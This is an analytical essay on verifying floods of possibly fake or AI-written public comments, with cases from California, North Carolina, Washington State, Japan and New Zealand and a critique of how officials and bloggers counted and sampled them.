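A usable callback starts with a random sample of all the comments. Accounts of the district's check describe the 172 as a small sample or subset, without mentioning random selection. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reported that the district first suspected the emails because of their language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to each message. If staff then picked the most suspicious ones to check, the results would have overstated the problem even if everyone had replied.

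The agency also needs several ways of reaching each person, such as email, telephone, a letter and, if necessary, a knock on the door. At least one of these contact details should come from a source other than the comment, because a forger can enter an email address they control and then confirm the forgery when the agency writes to it. A clerk who checks a petition against an official roll avoids this problem, because the roll existed before the petition did.

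An agency should fix the sample size before the first call, so that nobody can stop when the results look convenient. About 100 answers give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and this hardly changes whether the flood contains 20,000 comments or 20 million. At the district's reply rate of about 3%, getting 100 answers would have meant contacting about 3,400 people, and the answers would still have come only from the unusual few who reply. It is far better to draw 200 people and try to reach each of them four times. At five minutes an attempt, this would take one clerk under two working weeks.

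Some people will still not answer, and the agency should decide beforehand how to handle them. One established method is to choose a random sample of them, say 30 people, spend substantial money on finding them, and use their answers to represent everyone else who didn't respond. The agency can also check whether each person exists at the address given, which catches invented people.

If some people still don't answer, the agency should publish the share of false comments as a range. Suppose 120 of the 200 answer and 72 of them deny sending the comment. Then between 36% and 76% of the sample is false, depending on the 80 who didn't answer. Sampling error widens this range by several points at each end, but the agency could still say with confidence that more than a quarter of the comments were false. The same calculation with the district's five answers gives a range of 2% to 99%.

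The wording of the question matters too. The district sensibly asked people whether they had sent or authorised a comment. Showing them the text and asking whether they agreed to that message would also help, because some may have agreed only to support a cause.

### Why reading the emails does not settle it

An agency would much rather inspect the text of comments than telephone strangers, but early experiments were discouraging. In October 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, used the early language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal comment site, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. When Weiss asked people to tell some of the generated comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better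 than guessing. He told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested how officials would respond to such messages. They sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators on subjects including guns, schools and health care. Students wrote some of the emails and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the others. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. Machine-written letters therefore received much the same treatment as human ones, but this is limited evidence about whether legislators could tell them apart, since an office may answer every letter without wondering who wrote it.

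Those models were primitive by today's standards, but readers have also gained experience. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, people who often used language models for writing judged which of 300 articles were AI-written. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on one article. The articles were much longer than a typical email to a regulator, though, and a clerk with 20,000 emails does not have five experienced readers for each.

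Researchers can also see a slant in model-written comments when they compare them in bulk. Spangher and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the models they tested sided most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. Telling the models to write as particular kinds of people did not remove the slant. However, an average slant cannot be used to tell whether a model wrote a particular email, and a paid campaign would tell its model which side to take.

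The air district needed to know whether the people named on the emails had agreed to send them. Even a perfect AI detector would have shown only whether software wrote the text, so it would have flagged an AI-drafted letter from a real resident and missed a human-written one sent under a stolen name. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same point about the Southern California emails and argues that counterfeit comments call for verifying the sender instead of better text analysis.

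Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated. Such a system would check a comment's text but would not detect whether it was sent under a stolen name.

The district's best clues were that several messages had come from the same CiviClick email address under different people's names, and that another thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Neither proves forgery, but both were good reasons to start calling people. A platform that delivers letters for its users might send them all from one address, and plenty of real people sign letters without reading them.

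### The Bay Area and North Carolina

There is firmer evidence of impersonation in a smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Air District was also considering limits on gas appliances, and its board members received emails asking for more study of the economic effects. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the fossil fuel and utility industries, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), these emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, on behalf of a coalition backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group.

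The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the 85 people named in the emails obtained, or about 12%, had not consented. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said of his email, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

In spring 2026 the Bay Area district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for. The payment does not establish who funded the emails, because the Chronicle had reported on them in March, before that quarter began.

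In summer 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, each received between 1,000 and 1,500 emails supporting a gas pipeline, by one commissioner's count. The pipeline company, Williams, had used CiviClick's platform. Soraghan (2025) reported in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that two commissioners, a Democrat and a Republican, replied to some of the senders, who had no idea what the commissioners were talking about.

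Williams offered two explanations. A spokesperson said that residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page and that some might have forgotten. The company's local representative told the commissioners that supporters had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". This suggests that supporters had agreed to back gas projects in general, and that somebody then used that agreement to send a particular letter. The representative apologised for the volume of emails. The commissioners voted unanimously to ask federal officials to deny the permit unless they resolved the county's safety and environmental concerns. Commissioner Dan Besse said the emails had not helped the company.

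Like the Southern California district, Besse and his colleague wrote back to check the emails, and they had more success despite being less methodical. People may have answered because the two were elected representatives writing to residents of their own county. Their result is no better as an estimate, but they only wanted to know whether to trust the emails.

### Investigations and verification

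In March 2026, 22 state and local politicians asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both California campaigns. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes the emails as AI-generated. CiviClick disputes this, and an investigation might settle it. No investigation had opened when Takemura wrote that month, and none seems to have been publicly announced since. An investigator with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records of who clicked what and when. Those records would be far better evidence than any callback, and they could also clear the company.

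The district has said it is considering a "more aggressive" check of the existing comments, a secure online portal and human verification for every submission. State senator Christopher Cabaldon has introduced a bill, SB 1159, under which AI systems would not count as members of the public in California's open-meeting and public-records laws. The bill would let agencies ignore comments from software acting on its own. It would help less with emails sent under a real resident's name, because the agency must first discover that the resident did not send them.

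Asking commenters for a ZIP code would not stop someone from submitting comments under names from a marketing list, because those lists contain ZIP codes. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested this check, which is easy on the public and protects privacy. A portal that mailed a code to each commenter's registered address would be much harder to cheat, but it would also exclude people who move often or comment on the last day.

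A portal's checks also apply only to comments submitted through it. Klink's campaign encouraged people to write directly to board members, and the Bay Area emails went to members' own inboxes. Unless members agree to disregard how many emails they get, a campaign that cannot pass the portal's checks can email them directly.

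## Washington State's 2026 income tax sign-ins

Washington State's legislature publishes its sign-ins with names, so anyone can count them. In February 2026 the list showed more than 100,000 opponents of a new income tax, but some of the people listed supported the tax and had never signed in. Legislative leaders responded that they rely on people who testify in person. The state's voters decided on the same tax in November, so the list can be compared with the vote.

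Senate Bill 6346 taxes personal income above $1 million a year at 9.9%, starting in 2028. Washington had no income tax, and its voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in a century. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 22. It carried an emergency clause, which prevents opponents from forcing a referendum.

### The form and the totals

According to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026), the sign-in form asks for a name, an address, contact details and a position, and nobody appears to check whether the answers are true. GeekWire noted that the page has a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated software.

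The bill had two main hearings, each with its own sign-in list. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) reported more than 61,000 sign-ins against and about 19,000 for at the Senate hearing on 6 February, well above the 2025 property tax bill's record. The House hearing on 24 February drew far more. KVI (2026), a conservative talk radio station, reported final totals of 61,359 against in the Senate and 115,028 in the House, and added them up to "more than 170,000 people". That sum counts anyone who signed in at both hearings twice.

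### Shown and alleged

The day before the House hearing, Invest in Washington Now, a group that backed the tax, said in *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* that it had confirmed more than 100 people had been signed in against the bill without their consent. They included Senator Victoria Hunt, one of the bill's sponsors, former congressman Derek Kilmer, and Larry Delaney, president of the state teachers' union. Adam Glickman, an official of the care workers' union SEIU 775, found an entry in his name from 4:32 on a Thursday morning, when he was asleep.

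This is good evidence that impersonation happened. A namesake could explain some of the entries, since there may well be another Victoria Hunt in a state of nearly eight million people, but Glickman's entry also named his organisation. The scale is unknown, because the victims came forward themselves and people in public life are the most likely to look for their own names. Anyone seriously trying to pad the list would use the names of people who never look, and wouldn't sign up a bill's sponsor against her own bill, since she is bound to notice. These entries may therefore have been a prank.

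The group's larger claim was that by Sunday morning it had found 15,573 duplicates in the Senate list and 22,251 in the House list, with some names appearing 50 or 100 times. It conceded that some of the repeated names might just be common ones.

News coverage soon blurred the difference between duplicate and fake sign-ins. The Stranger reported that nearly 38,000 entries, the sum of the two figures, might be fraudulent. Representative April Berg, who chaired the House committee, opened the hearing by citing more than 19,000 entries, which FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* called "fake sign-ins". Berg told the station that her staff had looked for duplicates with "a quick control f", the keyboard shortcut for text search.

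A text search can find repeated names but cannot show why they repeat. *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, a post on Unmitigated Risk, a blog that defended the sign-ins, pointed out that the form doesn't confirm that an entry has gone through, so people submit again. Others submit again because they have changed their minds, and some entries come from different people with the same name. The blog estimated that Washington has about 800 people called John Smith.

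By that estimate, 110,000 sign-ins from residents picked at random would include about 11 people named John Smith. A name that appears 100 times needs another explanation, such as a joker, a script or a supporter who signed in repeatedly. Counting duplicates can also understate fraud, because a careful forger would use each name once.

Nobody has shown that AI was involved. Heather Weiner, who spoke for the accusers, told The Stranger "If it walks like a bot and quacks like a bot" and said she believed somebody had scraped the names from the internet. She cited entries that had arrived in quick succession and late at night. But when hundreds of people an hour use the form, entries will arrive seconds apart anyway. A language model would also have had nothing to write, since a sign-in is only a name and a choice between two boxes.

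According to the Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* (2026), followers of the caucus began responding to the suspicion of bots by posting "I'm not a bot. I signed in CON." FOX 13 found "definitely not a bot" beside some names on the official list.

### The leaders' answer

Democratic leaders took reporters' questions on 24 February, the day of the House hearing. Senator Manka Dhingra said the sign-ins were "not really helping us make decisions" about amending a bill or moving it out of committee, and that "we rely on people who actually come and testify in person". Senator Yasmin Trudeau doubted that everyone who signed in had read the bill. House Speaker Laurie Jinkins advised members to "focus less on numbers and more on quality of engagement".

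These quotations come from Unmitigated Risk's *The Signal They Chose to Ignore*, which was written to rebut them, but two other accounts are consistent with them. *Lawmakers should listen to public from all angles* (Welch, 2026), a newspaper column that also criticised the leaders, reported Dhingra's view in similar terms. According to Citizen Portal's *Legislative leaders say investigation underway after alleged automated sign‑ins* (2026), an AI-written summary of the leaders' session, Jinkins described the totals as informational.

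The leaders acted as they said they would. The committee approved the bill three days later, by nine votes to five with one member making no recommendation, and the governor signed it on 30 March. But sign-ins probably do matter sometimes. KUOW reported that the property tax bill died in a Senate committee in 2025, and Cornfield reported that the House version, which drew 16,027 sign-ins against and 2,183 for, eventually lost its controversial provision, though those measures may have been in trouble anyway.

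Sign-ins also have a formal use. According to Citizen Portal's *Leaders say investigation underway after questionable rapid online sign‑ins* (2026), another AI-written summary, Senate Majority Leader Jamie Pedersen said that a bill can go on the consent calendar, the Senate's list for uncontroversial bills, only if the committee is unanimous and there are no sign-ins. Presumably he meant no sign-ins against the bill. If that is right, one false entry could keep a minor bill off the list.

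### The Republican reply

Republicans admitted that the lists contained duplicates but argued that removing them made no difference. Representative Ed Orcutt, the senior Republican on the House committee, told FOX 13 that 100,000 "unique individuals" had signed in with concerns. Let's Go Washington, the group leading the opposition, said it had verified 101,062 of the 115,028 opposing sign-ins in the House (about 88%) and 53,430 of the 61,359 in the Senate (about 87%). KVI did not report how the group verified them. If it matched names against a list of residents, the sign-in under Derek Kilmer's name would have counted as verified.

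Citizen Portal's *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities* (2026), also written by AI, summarised two other checks. Representative Chris Corey said that just over 100,000 opponents had unique email addresses. That is weak evidence, because people signing in don't have to prove that their address works and can easily invent one. Senate Republicans said they had checked a little over 5,000 names and found about 450 duplicates, or under 9%.

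The 9% is a fair estimate of the overall share if they checked for duplicates by comparing each of the 5,000 names with the whole list. If they compared the 5,000 names only with one another, it could be far too low, because they would find a duplicate only when both copies were in the sample. A random sample of 5,000 out of 100,000 includes both copies of about one pair in 400.

Still, the Republicans had a good argument about the majority. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than ten to one in the House sign-ins, so more than nine in ten of the entries against would have to be false for the two sides to be even. Nobody has offered evidence of false entries on anything close to that scale.

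### Ninety thousand against nine thousand

The most detailed independent analysis is Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026). It uses a copy of the House list downloaded the evening before the hearing, when the list held 123,289 entries, and applies the same tests to both sides.

The first step was to remove names that appeared only overnight, on the assumption that most people in Washington are asleep then. This removed about 2,800 names against the bill, spread over five nights, and 807 in favour, all between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. on 20 February. That left 90,408 names against and 9,112 for.

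The blog calls these participants "legitimate", but its definition requires only that the name appeared at least once between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. That would include forged names submitted during those hours and exclude real people who signed in only overnight.

The analysis then argued that the strangest sign-ins were those supporting the bill. In the early hours of 20 February, 934 of them arrived at a steady rate of about 190 an hour. Two tests led the author to suspect that somebody had worked through a prepared list, perhaps by hiring workers abroad who charge $1 to $3 per thousand forms filled in by hand.

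#### Names that did not come back by day

Of the 934 overnight names, only 13.6% also appeared in the daytime list. In 10,000 random draws of 934 names from all the bill's supporters, the share on the daytime list was usually about 86%, and no draw came close to 13.6%.

The comparison is flawed because people need to sign in only once, so someone who signed in at 2 a.m. had no reason to do it again during the day. Most supporters signed in during the day, so most names drawn at random from the full list are daytime names. If everyone signed in once, the only overlap between overnight and daytime names would come from people who share a name, and it would be close to zero.

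The test also flagged names against the bill. On each of the five nights, only 21% to 25% of the overnight names against it also appeared by day, compared with the 90% to 94% expected under the method. The author took this to mean that both sides had suspicious entries at night. A simpler explanation is that the test flags anyone who signs in at night and doesn't sign in again during the day.

#### Names that did not repeat

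The second test relied on the absence of repeats. All 934 overnight names were different, whereas the author expected about 60 repeats.

The calculation works like the birthday puzzle, in which a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing two who share a birthday. If *n* people have names from a pool of *N* equally common ones, the expected number of repeats is roughly *n*² / 2*N*. The answer depends heavily on *N*. For 934 people:

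| Size of the name pool | Expected repeats | Chance of no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | about 60 | effectively zero |
| 200,000 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 300,000 | 1.5 | 23% |

The author's expectation of 60 therefore implies a pool of only about 7,000 names. The author concedes that a pool of 200,000 to 300,000 would undo the finding, but dismisses that size because it is 20 to 30 times the number of supporters who signed in.

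That confuses the number of supporters with the number of names they might have. The chance that two supporters share a name depends on how common names are in Washington, not on how many supporters there are. Among 934 random residents, the expected number of John Smiths is 0.1, so finding two would be rare. A pool of 300,000 is believable.

The small pool results from the author's formula, *N* = *u*² / (2*s* − *u*), where *s* is the number of daytime sign-ins and *u* the number of different names among them. The formula treats every daytime repeat as two people who share a name, although, according to the same blog, many are one person submitting twice. It also can never give a pool larger than the number of names already seen. Suppose 10,000 people signed in once each, all with different names. The formula would put the pool at 10,000 and predict about 42 repeats in any 934 of those sign-ins,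 although the list contains none.

The overnight batch is still odd. About one in nine sign-ins for the bill across the whole list repeated an earlier name, presumably because people submitted twice. If 934 people had used the same form overnight, at least a few should have done that too. So the author is probably right that somebody entered a prepared list.

But a prepared list can come from real supporters. Invest in Washington Now's *Sign in PRO to support the Millionaires Tax!* offered supporters a single form to sign in for every hearing on the bill. If the campaign removed duplicates and then entered those names all at once, the result would look just like the overnight batch, with no repeats and few names that also appeared during the day, because those people had already filled out the form. Whether the batch came from that form is unknown, but calling 50 of the 934 people would probably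 settle it.

KVI repeated a cruder claim, that most sign-ins for the bill arrived during waking hours in India. Those hours include the whole evening in Washington, when people are home from work.

### Ten to one, and then a vote

*The Signal They Chose to Ignore* defends the entries as real and argues that 90,000 responses amount to a survey with a margin of error of about 0.33 percentage points, a tenth of the margin for a typical poll of 1,000 people. The arithmetic is correct for a random sample. The post acknowledges that a margin of error strictly requires one but uses the figure anyway.

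A margin of error measures only random sampling error, so it doesn't apply to these sign-ins, whose participants chose to take part. Many signed in because somebody urged them to. The Senate Republicans credited the turnout to "an effective grassroots call to action", and anti-tax activist Tim Eyman sent out emails headed "98,000 CON & CLIMBING". With this kind of self-selection, a larger total only gives a more precise picture of the people who responded.

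The Senate and House hearings on the bill were 18 days apart. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one on the Senate sign-in list and by about ten to one on the House list. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in 18 days, but a campaign's mailing effort easily can.

The blog said that if opinion were evenly split, opponents would have to be ten times as motivated to sign in as supporters, and that nobody had suggested how that could happen. The November vote is a fair test of whether opinion was evenly split. Opponents could not force a referendum, but they could propose a new law to repeal the tax, and *It’s official* (Cornfield, 2026) reported in July that the question would be on the ballot. *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (OPB, 2026) reported that 58.1% of the votes counted on election night were for keeping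 the tax. The repeal's backers conceded within days, according to *Washington ‘Millionaires Tax’ is Upheld as Initiative 645 Fails* (Bramwell, 2026).

| Measure | Share for the tax, among those taking a side |
|---|---|
| Senate sign-ins, 6 February | 24% |
| House sign-ins, after the blog's removals | 9% |
| Repeal vote, election-night count | 58% |

If public opinion in February matched the November vote, opponents were about 14 times as likely as supporters to sign in for the House hearing. The split among sign-ins differed from the November result by 49 points, roughly 150 times the claimed margin of error.

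The comparison isn't perfect. Voters are also a self-selected group, and nine months had passed, the House had added tax cuts to the bill, and the campaign to keep the tax had raised more than three times as much money as the campaign to repeal it. Yet an ordinary poll taken early in the year, before any of these changes, came much closer. The DHM Research poll, cited by Krieg in *Republicans Brag About 100k “Con” Sign Ins For Millionaires Tax*, found 61% support.

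The accusers and defenders were mostly arguing about the wrong thing. Most of the 115,000 entries probably came from real opponents, but even with every fake removed, the total would still have been a very bad guide to public opinion in the state.

### What the hearing provided

The leaders' preferred alternative has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The Washington House Finance Committee's *House Bill Report ESSB 6346* (2026) lists the people who spoke on 24 February. Counting the two people listed twice only once, 40 speakers were for the tax, 32 were against and four had other positions. More than 20 others signed up to testify but did not.

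Of the speakers who took a side, 56% were in favour. That is close to the November vote, but probably by luck, because a chair who alternates between the two sides will get a nearly even split whatever the public thinks. About half of the speakers named an organisation, a business or a public office. Unmitigated Risk published a photograph of the earlier Senate hearing, showing a room full of people in matching purple shirts and teal sashes, and called it the physical equivalent of a sign-in campaign.

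The strongest objection to requiring people to comment in person is that some cannot come. The House hearing began at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday in Olympia. The blog gives the examples of a small business owner in Spokane, a nurse on shift and a retired teacher in Yakima. Welch adds that people may need childcare and have to drive across the state, then wait hours for perhaps one minute at the microphone. San Francisco's experience with in-person comment offers some evidence of who is kept away.

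Washington also lets people testify remotely, so the testimony Dhingra called "in person" is partly online. Former state attorney general Rob McKenna, for example, opposed the bill by video. Testimony is much harder to flood than the sign-in list because a committee hears only a few dozen people, and each must speak and can face questions. But the limit on speakers also means some people who want to testify can't. In 2025, according to Cornfield, House committees heard about three quarters of those who signed up to testify.

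Hearings are much better than sign-ins at supplying facts. Visit Seattle, which promotes the city to tourists and conference organisers, testified that the tax could cost the city conventions. Three days later the committee amended the bill to exempt some of the income that out-of-state speakers earn at conventions. The testimony may not have caused the change, since the organisation may also have made its case privately, but the committee could not have learned from sign-ins alone that speakers' fees were the problem.

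Dhingra's answer makes sense if the committee wanted information of this kind, but not if it wanted to know how the state felt, because 76 speakers are no better a measure of that than 123,289 sign-ins. The leaders would have done better to say that neither channel measures public opinion and to point to a poll.

### The investigation and the form

In her official statement, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (Washington State House Democrats), Berg described "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data". She said the chief clerk's office was investigating and planned to improve the system. Bernard Dean, the chief clerk, confirmed this to KUOW. The attorney general's office said only that it had received the accusers' letter and does not generally comment on possible investigations. Neither office appears to have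 published any findings by early December 2026.

The leaders announced no immediate change to the form. They said technical staff would study fixes between sessions, in the hope of having a solution before the next session. One Senate leader described a tension between verifying people's identities and keeping the process easy to join. Republicans also asked for stronger verification, so the two parties agree on at least that point.

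The investigators have evidence that outsiders do not, because the public list leaves out IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Server logs, if the legislature kept them, could distinguish a person who submitted twice from home from a block of entries sent through a commercial data centre, but they would not prove who was typing.

A callback sample would be simpler, because the form collects contact details. If staff had reached 100 randomly chosen opponents and none had denied signing in, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the entries, or about 3,500, were false. That would have taken a few days, and Berg would not have needed to say that the manipulation had "called into question every sign in on this bill".

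Arizona offers a possible longer-term model. Its legislature's online system for registering a position, Request to Speak, has required new users to activate their accounts once at a kiosk in the state Capitol, though the details may have changed. They can then register their views from home. Requiring one trip per account would make it very laborious to sign in under 100,000 false names, and would burden honest users far less than travelling to every hearing.

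It would still be a heavy burden in Washington, where Spokane is roughly 300 miles from Olympia, unless the state also put kiosks in county offices or libraries. Unless somebody checks identity documents at the kiosk, an organiser with a list of names could activate a hundred accounts in an afternoon. The people most willing to make the trip would also be those a campaign had already mobilised, so even if every sign-in came from a real resident, the count could be ten to one against a tax that most voters wanted to keep.

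## Floods sent by real people in Japan and New Zealand

In early 2025, officials in Japan and New Zealand received tens or hundreds of thousands of comments on a few contentious proposals. Many comments were identical, and some senders had apparently used AI. But neither country's officials reported finding stolen names or invented people in significant numbers, so the senders seem to have been real.

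A New Zealand minister dismissed nearly all the comments on one proposal as the work of bots. This is the false alarm problem, in which officials treat genuine comments as synthetic. It gets worse as fake comments become more common, because claims that comments are fake become easier to believe.

### Forty-six people and an energy plan

Japan's draft energy plan, open for comment that winter, called for maximum use of nuclear power, nearly 14 years after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The industry ministry found that 46 people each sent ten or more comments. Together they sent 3,940, about a tenth of the total, and most opposed nuclear power. One person sent 457. These figures come from a Sankei newspaper report reproduced in *Massive pubic comment submission with generated AI* (nishio, 2025).

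The ministry believed the 46 had used AI. It had seen exchanges on X and the messaging app LINE in which people drafted comments with a chatbot, and cases of several people working in shifts. The exchanges are good evidence that some senders used AI, but they don't show how many of the 3,940 comments a model wrote. A person could easily have written one of the repeated comments without AI: "I am absolutely against restarting nuclear power plants and building new ones!!!!"

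The rules partly encouraged repeat comments. The climate group Kiko Network (2025) explained in a question-and-answer guide that the government wanted one opinion per form, that a person could send as many forms as they liked, and that giving a name was optional. Somebody with ten points to make was therefore supposed to send ten comments, though it is hard to believe that anyone had 457 separate points.

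If the 46 heavy senders' 3,940 comments were a tenth of the total, about 36,000 others came from people who sent nine or fewer each, so there were at least 4,000 of those people. That minimum assumes the ministry caught all the heavy senders, which is uncertain when names are optional. Still, counting each of the 46 once would lower the total by only a tenth and leave a large body of comments that nobody had called suspicious.

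### 207,000 comments about soil

The soil consultation was about five times as large. After the 2011 accident, workers removed about 14 million cubic metres of contaminated soil and other waste from around people's homes in Fukushima, and the government must by law dispose of it outside the prefecture by March 2045. To reduce that volume, the environment ministry wants to reuse the less radioactive soil. It received 207,000 comments on the standards for doing so, and 96% of them had matching wording, according to Nikkei newspaper reports cited in *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Tokyo group that opposes nuclear power.

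At least one citizens' group, 放射能拡散に反対する会, had supplied wording. Its leaflet against reusing the soil, *放射能汚染土再利用を許さない 私たちのパブコメ №1* (2025), urged readers to send in the comment "Please stop reusing radioactive contaminated soil!" It also printed a full comment by one opponent, who warned that radioactive dust could escape for 190 years. That is how long soil at the limit of 8,000 becquerels per kilogram takes to decay to 100, the level at which Japan stops treating material as radioactive. The arithmetic is right for caesium-137, the main long-lived contaminant, which loses half its radioactivity every 30 years.

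The 96% figure doesn't show how many people took part. It would be the same whether 200,000 people each copied a sentence once or 2,000 people each sent it 100 times. The energy figures are more useful because the industry ministry linked comments to senders.

The 207,000 comments also don't show what the country thought, but the environment ministry also asks the public about the soil in a yearly web survey. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *令和６年度WEBアンケート結果* (2024) describes the November 2024 round, which questioned 3,600 people aged 20 to 75. About 25% of respondents outside Fukushima and 39% inside favoured reuse. The figures rose to 27.0% and 44.6% in the next round, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *今年度のアンケート結果と翌年度の取組方針について* (2026). Neither round found a majority in favour, but the survey doesn't show majority opposition either, because the remaining respondents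 include people with no firm view.

The survey has faults too, although no one could submit 457 responses to it. Half of the 2024 respondents had answered in earlier years, so they had thought about the soil more than most people. It also overrepresented Hokkaido, with 385 respondents there and 435 in the Tokyo region, which has many times the population.

Japan's Ministry of the Environment published its answers to the main objections in *復興再生利用について* on 28 March 2025, four days before the standards took effect.

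### Does an AI-drafted comment count?

Japanese law did not forbid AI-written comments. An official told the Yomiuri newspaper in 2023 that each agency could decide whether to reflect them in policy, according to Asia News Network's *AI-generated text undermining societal norms in Japan* (2023). By spring 2025, the press was reporting that officials were concerned about comments that were identical, AI-written or anonymous, as well as repeat senders and people who wrote only "No".

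CNIC answered each complaint. It argued that a chatbot writes on the sender's instructions, so the result "certainly represents the person's opinion". It said a bare "No" is also an opinion, since otherwise referendums would be pointless. It added that government employees who disagree with policy have good reason to stay anonymous, and that the site's 6,000-character limit forces some people to send several comments.

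A comment written with AI can still show which side its sender is on, but it is weaker evidence of the sender's reasons. In 2023 Kenji Suzuki, a patent attorney in Yokohama, asked ChatGPT to rewrite a plain statement on intellectual property in the style of a mischievous young chief executive. It produced a line about management design being "pretty cool", which Suzuki said he would never have thought of. He read it and sent it anyway, so it was lawfully his comment, but an official would be wrong to treat the line as evidence of how patent attorneys think.

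The referendum comparison also weakens CNIC's defence of repeat comments. A referendum can count a bare "No" because each voter has only one vote, but officials cannot enforce that limit on the anonymous commenters CNIC wants to protect.

The clearest sign of tighter checks is a small change in the personal details requested. In July 2026, *意見公募要領* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, asked people using the online form for a name, address, postcode and telephone number or email address, whereas personal details had been optional for the energy plan. This may be one ministry's practice and not a new national rule. The July consultation was about residential proxies, which route internet traffic through devices in other people's homes. Blocking repeat senders by internet address is unreliable because someone using these proxies can appear to write from thousands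 of households. It can also block legitimate comments, since a family or university may share one address.

Agencies are also looking for faster ways to read comments. One central government agency has tested a language model on the comments it receives, according to an article on the trade site Electronics Media that reads like the vendor's own account. *Comparative Analysis of Public Comments on Japan's Energy Policy* (Ishii, Kameda and Kurasaka, 2026) groups comments sentence by sentence according to meaning, which can put reworded versions of one argument together.

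CNIC suggests a reason people send so many comments. Japanese ministries usually ask for comments only after they have settled a draft with the interested parties. CNIC noted that the energy plan dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible, and that the government attributed the change to requests from the industry and from local governments that host nuclear plants. People who think their arguments will change nothing may well rely on the number of comments instead.

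### Three hundred thousand submissions in New Zealand

New Zealand's Parliament sends most bills to a select committee, a small group of MPs that takes written submissions from the public and hears some people speak. In late 2024 it sent the Treaty Principles Bill to a select committee. The bill would have defined the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. David Seymour, leader of ACT, a small party in the governing coalition, proposed the bill. His coalition partners had promised to support it only at its first reading.

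The select committee considering New Zealand's Treaty principles bill received more than 307,000 submissions, according to The Spinoff's *Select committee recommends scrapping Treaty principles bill amid huge opposition* (2025). The previous record was about 107,000. Half of the online submissions arrived on the last day, and Parliament's website worked so poorly that the committee extended the deadline. The Clerk of the House, David Wilson, later said that his cybersecurity staff knew of no automated submissions, although a surge like that could look like a bot attack.

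The committee did screen submissions. Pearse (2025), in *Justice committee unable to hear all oral submissions on Treaty Principles Bill*, reported that the committee would return duplicates and anything sent under initials, a first name alone or an obvious pseudonym. This would catch a careless faker, but a submission under an invented first name and surname would get through.

About 16,000 people asked to speak to the Justice Committee about the Treaty Principles Bill. The committee heard 529 of them, about one in 30, in roughly 80 hours over five weeks, according to RNZ's *Justice Select committee calls for Treaty Principles Bill to be scrapped* (2025). Members from each party nominated the speakers for the first week, according to RNZ's *Treaty Principles Bill* (2025). The Rotorua Daily Post reported that the full committee sat for 20 hours, then split into two sub-committees that each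 heard 30 hours of submissions. Splitting let the committee hear more people in the same number of weeks, but only about half of the MPs heard each of those speakers.

Speakers opposed the bill by 85% to 10%, and the written submissions were similar, at 90% to 8%. This agreement is weak evidence about public opinion, because both groups were self-selected and politicians chose at least some of the speakers.

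The committee recommended in April 2025 that the bill go no further, and Parliament voted it down the following week. The submissions had little to do with the defeat, since Seymour's partners had already said they would vote against the bill. When the committee reported, its staff were still vetting about 197,000 submissions that had not been released. A flood of submissions can therefore overwhelm a parliament even when none of them are fake.

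### The minister and the bots

Seymour was also promoting the Regulatory Standards Bill, which sets out principles for good lawmaking, with an emphasis on property rights, and creates a board to judge laws against those principles. His ministry first consulted the public on a discussion document, and that consultation closed on 13 January 2025, a day before the extended deadline for the Treaty bill.

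The ministry received 22,821 submissions. Of these, 20,108 (88%) opposed the proposal, 76 supported it wholly or partly, and the rest took no clear position. In an interview a few months later, Seymour said that 99.5% of the submissions existed because "somebody figured out how to make a bot make fake submissions". Asked for evidence, he said, "we've looked at them". RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025) reports the exchange.

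His officials had told him otherwise in a briefing dated 21 February, *Regulatory Standards Bill* (Ministry for Regulation, 2025). They wrote that many submissions followed templates but that these "appear to be genuine submissions from members of the public". A first check of email addresses had found no evidence of spam bots. When someone requested the evidence for the 99.5% figure under New Zealand's freedom of information law, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) replied in July that the information did not exist.

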